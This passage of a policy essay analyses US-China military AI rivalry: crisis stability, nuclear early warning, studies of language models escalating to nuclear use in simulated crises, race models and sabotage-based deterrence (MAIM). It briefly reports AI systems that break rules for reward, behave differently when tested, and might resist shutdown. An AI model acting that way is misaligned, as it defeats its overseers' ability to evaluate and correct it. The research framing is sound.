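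China argues that the United States seeks dominance and calls it defence. American forces operate close to China's coast, while Chinese forces have no comparable presence near California. Washington's *AI Action Plan* of 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Hegseth's department promised military AI dominance six months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China can never get ahead of the United States. An American official would answer that the alliances in Asia exist because Japan, the Philippines and others want them, and that a lead in AI is the surest protection against a rival's lead. Beijing could use the same argument about AI to defend a Chinese lead.

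Scholars disagree about China's aims as sharply as the governments do, often after reading similar material. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi used Communist Party texts to argue that China has pursued a strategy since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan also used official Chinese statements, but concluded that China's aims, though they include Taiwan, are limited and long-standing and mostly concern its own borders and political stability.

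In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), Charles Glaser saw both fear and ambition in China's behavior. In his view, Beijing was determined to have Taiwan, but the American commitment to the island also made China less secure and encouraged it to arm. He proposed that Washington end the commitment if Beijing settled its maritime disputes peacefully and accepted a lasting American military role in East Asia. The bargain would be terrible for Taiwan, but it would remove the most likely cause of war if Glaser is right that China's other aims are limited. If Doshi is right, it would put an ambitious China in a better position to ask for more.

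Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether China or the United States is content with the present order as a whole, rather than on each issue. Over Taiwan, the two governments want incompatible things, and misreading each other worsens a conflict that would exist anyway. Over AI and chips, Washington feels safe only with a lead, and Beijing does not feel safe while Washington has one, which is close to what Jervis called a deep security dilemma. Preparations to attack power grids fit the ordinary security dilemma best, because both countries would probably be better off if neither made them. They might agree to stop if each could check that the other had stopped.

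### Evidence that would separate fear from ambition

New weapons alone are poor evidence of a country's intentions. In early 2025, observers photographed Chinese barges that can link up to form a pier, so that tanks can drive ashore without a harbour. The barges have few uses other than an invasion. But even if China wanted only to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, it would need a believable threat to invade, so it might build the same barges.

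A government would reveal more by how it responds when its rival gives it less to fear. The table lists some tests that would not require access to secret records.

| Event | A mainly fearful government | A mainly ambitious government |
|---|---|---|
| Washington firmly opposes Taiwanese independence and keeps long-range weapons off the island | Beijing cuts back its exercises around Taiwan | Beijing keeps up the pressure or asks for more |
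| Beijing stops building landing craft and moves forces away from the strait | Washington buys fewer drones for the region | Washington keeps buying and presses its advantage |
| Chinese firms offer credible proof that certain chips serve only civilian uses | Washington licenses those chips | Washington refuses them anyway |
| One side proposes equal limits that both can check | The other accepts, or haggles over the checks | The other accepts only limits that keep it ahead |

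No single action would show whether fear or ambition drives a government's build-up. An ambitious government might cut back its exercises for a year to see what else it could gain, and a frightened one might continue them because it doubted its rival's promise. Domestic politics can also produce either result. The January 2026 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China looks like evidence against a policy of holding China back at any cost, but Nvidia wanted the sales, so its interests may also explain the decision. Confidence that a government is acting out of fear should grow if it repeatedly gives up something valuable when its rival becomes less threatening, especially if powerful people at home object.

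Neither government has tested whether its rival's actions over Taiwan are driven only by fear. To do so, Washington would have to risk weakening the island's defence, and Beijing would have to give up some of the pressure that it thinks prevents independence. Each could lose a good deal if its rival had other motives.

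## Could military AI turn a crisis into a war neither side wants?

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Without it, the United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if both would rather not fight, because each might think that striking first is better than being struck.

Suppose each state values peace at 0, a war it starts at −5 and a war its rival starts at −10. It should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is below 50 per cent. But the rival is making the same calculation, so each side also has to consider how frightened the other is. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as two rational players worry about each other's worries. For example, suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking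 for its own reasons, and each percentage point in the perceived chance that the other will attack adds half a point to its own. Each side's chance of attacking then rises to 10 per cent. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, it rises to 25 per cent.

Nuclear powers try to weaken this effect by putting some of their weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, for example on submarines. A state that can retaliate after absorbing an attack has a secure second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. If both sides have it, neither gains much by striking first.

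### Early warning and command

Rendall and colleagues warn that automating warfare will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and officials spend part of that time working out whether the attack is real. Software that analyses the warning faster would leave leaders more time, and CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists longer decision time among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. But if the rival uses AI to plan and launch attacks faster, leaders may get less warning.

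False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because leaders have more reason to believe them. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in 100, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. AI that reduced false alarms would help a great deal, but engineers have almost no data from real nuclear attacks to test it on.

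In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could miss considerations like this, which people grasp intuitively, and that leaders could rely on AI too much. The evidence that people trust AI too much is mixed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise on nuclear command, participants tended to discount information from the AI. Officers who have used a system for years without trouble might trust it more.

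An enemy could also feed the software false data, or a third party could use AI to fake evidence of an attack. A government that knew this might also distrust true warnings and reassurances. Undetected intruders in a command network would add to the danger. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing its systems are already compromised. It would overestimate its chances, and the intruder might be confident too, so both could expect to win.

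The United States plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. It also relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. If nuclear and conventional systems shared satellites or networks, a Chinese attack meant to blind American drones near Taiwan could also degrade nuclear command, and Washington might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike.

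A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might automate its response. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders had been killed. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make retaliation more certain, which discourages a first strike, but it would also remove the officer who might recognise a false alarm. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI could still shape the warnings and options those humans receive.

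### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The fear of a first strike would be much stronger if AI could find the weapons a state is counting on for retaliation. China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on submarines and some on trucks, and AI could help an enemy track them by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned of more dangerous nuclear crises as a result.

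In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. If it had a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the results were independent, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The results would not be independent, because one software error could spare many launchers at once. Nor could anyone rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could even give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds.

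The defender can also make the search harder in many ways, some of them cheap. It can deploy decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its launch systems from outside networks. It could also keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention camouflage, tunnels and moving at night. If a state hides 50 real launchers among 200 convincing decoys, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 250.

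The most recent evidence on submarines supports Fearon. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) assessed quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. Only AI that improves passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, offered a real but incremental gain in detection. Sanchez concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive an attack today. China's submarines may not be among them, since they are generally thought to be noisier than American ones.

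*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues, contrary to Fearon, that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. Fearon's argument is stronger if the defender has time to respond than if the lead appears suddenly, because decoys and tunnels take time to build, and the defender may not know which of its hiding places the attacker's software has found.

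Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis". Leaders can act on such fears even if the technology for finding missiles would fail. For example, Chinese commanders who suspected that American software could track their truck-mounted missiles might order the trucks out of their bases early in a crisis. This would make the missiles harder to destroy, but American analysts would see nuclear missiles moving into firing positions.

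Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Fearon suggests that a state worried about interference could program its missiles before launch so they need no further contact, and admits that this would be dangerous. He also expects a state facing a near-perfect missile defence would be tempted to smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. Either step might preserve the ability to retaliate, but an accident or discovery during a crisis could start the war the state was trying to prevent.

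### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also studied how language models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders or advisers. The first well-known experiments, from 2024, used models that are now obsolete. In one, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run fictional countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones and rarely used nuclear weapons.

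In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation at King's College London. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took turns leading two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side's model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and each had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

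In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the figure for nuclear threats, which were also nearly universal. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
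|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war include simulated accidents, in which Payne's program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted 46 accidents across the 21 games and objected that Payne's totals mixed them with the models' own decisions.

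Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained, using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games, and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem much more cautious than it proved to be.

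Nuclear threats seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory, but one whose country had suffered nuclear strikes could still win.

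### Changing the model, the country and the language

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent test. It asked eight American and Chinese models for advice in 151 separate scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, instead of playing out a whole crisis. The researchers varied the country being advised and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences about threats to national survival and nuclear options. They ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

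In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, but the scenarios did not reward escalation with territory and left no time for a spiral to develop. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. For example, in a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

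The models were often inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

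Language can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game, running each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. Touchent designed the game so that the opponent could not retaliate and launching guaranteed victory at no risk, and did not mention civilians in the prompt. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs but 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, recommended a launch at least 83 per cent of the time in every scenario and language.

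Touchent did not test Chinese, but if the effect extends to it, American and Chinese staffs could ask similar models about the same crisis and get systematically different advice, without either side knowing what advice the other had received.

### What simulated play can show about governments

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would decide on a nuclear war. Unlike those people, a model does not fear for its family or answer to a cabinet. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models trained on these texts would learn an exaggerated picture.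 This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

The experiments can show that a model's advice changes with details that should not matter, which is a good reason not to rely on a single answer. They can also show how models differ. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, whereas Claude and Gemini threatened an all-out strike within 16. If governments used such systems, the course of a crisis might depend partly on which models they had bought.

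The experiments can't show how often governments would go to war, or whether AI advice would make that more likely. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), though he added that armed forces already use models for decision support. Human staff might discard a model's reckless suggestions, or they might come to treat a nuclear threat as normal because the model kept listing it as an option. To find out, researchers would have to put similar groups of officials through the same simulated crisis, some with AI advice and some without. Jensen and colleagues, who had no human answers to compare with the models', recommend this kind of research.

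### Could better information prevent a war?

Sarah Kreps's chapter of the RAND volume makes the main case that AI could calm a crisis. She argues that most crises escalate because rivals misread each other's signals, intentions or limits. Future AI could forecast how a blockade would affect the other side's domestic politics, or how its leaders would interpret a troop movement. If rival governments built separate forecasting systems but tested them against common assumptions, they might at least agree on which steps were dangerous. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

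Kreps has in mind systems far more capable than today's, and in 2025 she thought they were 15 to 30 years away. She accepts that errors could build up if leaders trusted the forecasts too much. Fearon raises a harder problem in the same volume. It would be very difficult to tell whether an AI forecast of a war between two powers with large nuclear arsenals was better than a human guess. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but there has never been a war of this kind to check a forecast against.

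Payne's games show why predicting an opponent well on average might not be enough. The models generally did so in the open-ended games. But just before GPT-5.2 attacked at the end of one game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, and still predicted only another threat.

Kreps's argument is strongest for information about intentions and preparations that both sides can see, such as satellite images showing that China has not loaded its landing ships. It is weakest for information that one side could use to choose targets, such as the location of China's mobile missiles.

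### Deterring in peacetime, provoking in a crisis

The same AI can strengthen deterrence in peacetime and make a crisis more dangerous. Take again the state that values a war it starts at −5 and a war its rival starts at −10. Suppose the rival acquires AI that makes any war much worse for this state, especially if the rival strikes first and destroys the state's command networks. The state now values a war it starts at −20 and a war the rival starts at −80.

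| Chance that the rival is about to attack | Without the rival's AI | With the rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (peacetime) | Waiting −0.1, attacking −5: waits | Waiting −0.8, attacking −20: waits |
| 30% (crisis) | Waiting −3, attacking −5: waits | Waiting −24, attacking −20: attacks |

In peacetime the AI deters attack, as deterrence theory predicts, because attacking looks four times as bad as before, but in the crisis it causes the attack it was meant to prevent. The state is no more aggressive than before and still prefers peace to any war, but it has more to fear from waiting. A 25 per cent chance of being attacked is now enough to make it strike, whereas previously the chance had to reach 50 per cent.

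A government that studied only the quiet years would conclude that its AI was keeping the peace, and could go on believing this until the first serious crisis. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Leaders deliberately let the danger rise in the hope that the other side will give way. If AI leads a frightened rival to attack at a lower level of danger, those leaders have less room for error.

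The danger depends heavily on whether weapons will still work if their owner waits to use them. Drones parked at a few bases would tempt China to destroy them at the start of a crisis and press American commanders to use them before that happened. If the same drones were hidden in small groups across Taiwan, they could still sink landing craft after a Chinese attack, so neither side would gain as much by striking first. Fearon recommends protecting American missiles in the western Pacific for the same reason. Such protection would not settle Beijing's political objection to arming Taiwan, or its worry that the network guiding the drones could also track China's nuclear missiles.

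## Does a race to superintelligence change the logic?

Most military AI gives a state an advantage that its rival can survive and eventually copy. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, might give the rival no chance to do either. Some strategists expect that the first state to develop it would gain a permanent lead. A government that believes this has far more to fear from coming second, and more reason to attack a rival that is about to develop it first.

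Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told a House committee in 2025 that the United States was in two races. One was with China, for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted the country to win it by adopting AI faster and cutting regulation. The other was towards superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived", because the danger came from the technology as well as the rival.

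The two races are hard to keep apart if the same work advances both. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, so a government could seek a general lead in technology without starting one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests otherwise, since a company that builds a better model for programming probably also gets one that is better at AI research, whether or not it wanted that. Recent experience favours Abecassis's view. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI.

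### How a small lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI), distinguishes it from a lesser kind of dominance. An AI-built cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would let a state subdue its rivals, but the state would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not, because it could also find or block those weapons.

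Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If American research then sped up tenfold, the United States would make about five years of ordinary progress in the six months before China reached the point where the speed-up began.

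Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage requires a jump in military capability, because rivals could keep rough parity with a gradual improvement, and that the jump must defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are a reason to doubt that it would. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether there would be such a jump. They agree that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but say it might not overwhelm a country one step behind. The leader would then need to be many steps ahead.

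Followers can also catch up by training their models on the outputs of the leader's model or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five withstands the best-resourced states. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to run and improve a stolen model. If recursive self-improvement had already begun, that model might be out of date within weeks.

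Nobody can know in advance whether a race to superintelligence changes the logic of deterrence, and governments may act before anyone does. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A false belief that a rival is close to a decisive advantage could start a war as easily as a true one.

### Why the belief sharpens the dilemma

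In the two-state game, expecting lasting dominance was enough to turn a problem of trust into a contest in which building is always the better choice. Superintelligence would add a deadline, because a state that expects its rival to gain a strategic monopoly next year may think it must act before then or lose the chance. A state that falls behind in drones can still buy more next year.

Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for racing using its own assumptions. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage must expect China to think so too, and to regard an American project as a threat to its survival. In their view, Washington could avoid the risk of war only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But the argument for racing already assumes that rivals are well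 informed. A project needing huge data centres would be hard to hide. And if China thinks it can win, the American lead must be small.

A state that expected to lose the race might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the other side would not answer with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered a similar preventive attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

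Rendall and colleagues see further reasons for restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if they saw that a rival's AI was already rapidly improving itself. They also fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

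### A danger both sides share

A race to superintelligence differs from other contests over military AI, in which one side's accident usually benefits the other. The United States gains if a Chinese drone fails in battle, but Americans could be among the victims if a Chinese laboratory loses control of a superintelligent system.

The fear comes from how developers train AI. They reward a system for behaviour that seems to match what they want, but the system may learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite current systems that knowingly broke rules to get rewards, and others that can detect when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A system could be dangerous without hating people, because almost any lasting goal would give it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. If it were much cleverer than its operators, it might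 succeed.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the odds, but they argue that a weapon able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner if nobody controlled it. People who doubt that it could overwhelm its owner therefore have to explain why they think it could overwhelm a superpower.

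Competition makes governments more willing to take risks. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent because they would see losing to the rival as just as bad.

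The shared danger also gives each side a reason to help the other avoid mistakes. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that a country that learned how to control advanced AI would have the same motive to tell its rivals how to do it.

### A model of the race

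*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

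A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have skill levels of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is complete (*e* = 1). The stronger team can choose a safety level only as high as its lead, 0.3, without risking defeat. This gives it a score of 0.5, which the weaker team could match only by abandoning all precautions. A win for the weaker team would then mean certain disaster, so it has nothing to gain by trying. The stronger team wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's skill were 0.7, the stronger team's safety level would be only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

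The model gives the average danger when skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill affects the result more than cutting corners does. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four cases.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
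| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger is lowest in each row when the teams know least. In the second row, a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill, including its own, raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point for each point of safety it gives up. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the added danger cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut precautions. Once both teams know they are close, each knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the race, and the leader has to cut too to stay ahead.

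More knowledge sometimes makes the race safer. When there is less enmity, as in the third row, teams that know everyone's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. A weak team that knows only its own skill takes risks without knowing that its rival is weak too.

These results complicate Sarah Kreps's argument that a more open race would be calmer, because news that a rival had nearly caught up could frighten both sides into cutting tests. But the model covers only information about skill, and it would not apply if teams could check each other's precautions and agree to keep them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects for this reason, and note that secrecy about progress can make trust harder to build.

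The model simplifies a real race in ways that would matter. It has a single finishing line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It also has no way for one team to attack another, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the possibility of attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that any great power would act to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even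 after being attacked.

"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out a series of increasingly severe actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would start by spying on the project. It could then interfere secretly, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Such damage might pass for bad luck, because training often goes wrong anyway. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI.

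Most of this is deterrence by denial, because the sabotage is meant to make the bid fail. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself. A giant data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable without care. They recommend that rivals explain in advance which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, put large data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that neither could feel safe enough to attack.

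### Would the threat of sabotage work?

To deter a rival, a state must first make clear what would provoke it. Wildeford and Delaney contrast a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, with AI development, which a country can advance in many small steps that each seem too minor to fight over. Hendrycks proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Abecassis replied in the MIRI essay that this is the latest point at which anyone could react, since some people expect AI that improves itself to advance too fast for a rival to respond.

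Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how much damage would be enough, yet no enemy has taken down the power grid. The example illustrates how a vague threshold can be useful, but it fits harmful acts better than research. Blacking out a country is plainly hostile, while automating one more stage of AI research looks like routine company work.

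Even if states agreed on a line, each would need to know when its rival had crossed it. Data centres are easy to find because they are large and hot, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single flaw in a messaging program or a phone would be enough to spy on most companies. But finding a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and developers often cannot predict how capable a new model will be. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this argument circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

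Sabotage might also delay a project rather than stop it. Engineers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed the work but never stopped it, though he admits the sample is small.

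Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise what may be the hardest problem with threatening sabotage. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat adds little reason to give it up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values giving up its bid for superintelligence at 0, a successful bid at 10 and a sabotaged one at −2, because it has wasted its money. Trying is then worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 83 per cent likely to succeed. If the saboteur also attacks other targets, so that a failed bid is worth −10, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. A rival that doubts its ability to stop the project will therefore be tempted to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war than sabotage alone.

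Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The threat would force that state to spend money on protection and might discourage it from using the riskiest methods. If it still refused all inspection and fortified its data centres, other states would have a clearer idea of its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original, because it presents MAIM more as a way to slow a race and gather information than as a way to prevent a race.

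Nearly all the critics worry about escalation. Under a policy announced in 2018, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear retaliation even if it used only cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the chance of American domination to that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if better security blocked the quieter methods, only missiles would be left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

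Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to discuss the rules first. That is a good reason to talk about thresholds, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter a rival. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

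If the two governments were already in this position, one might expect more sabotage. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not yet visibly trying to stop each other's AI progress except through export controls. Secret attacks may have gone unnoticed, or neither government may believe that superintelligence is close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concedes that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable they would be.

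Deterrence of this kind would probably not last. Better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, so advanced projects could eventually become small enough to hide. Sabotaging data centres does not stop researchers from finding these improvements. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements.

### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

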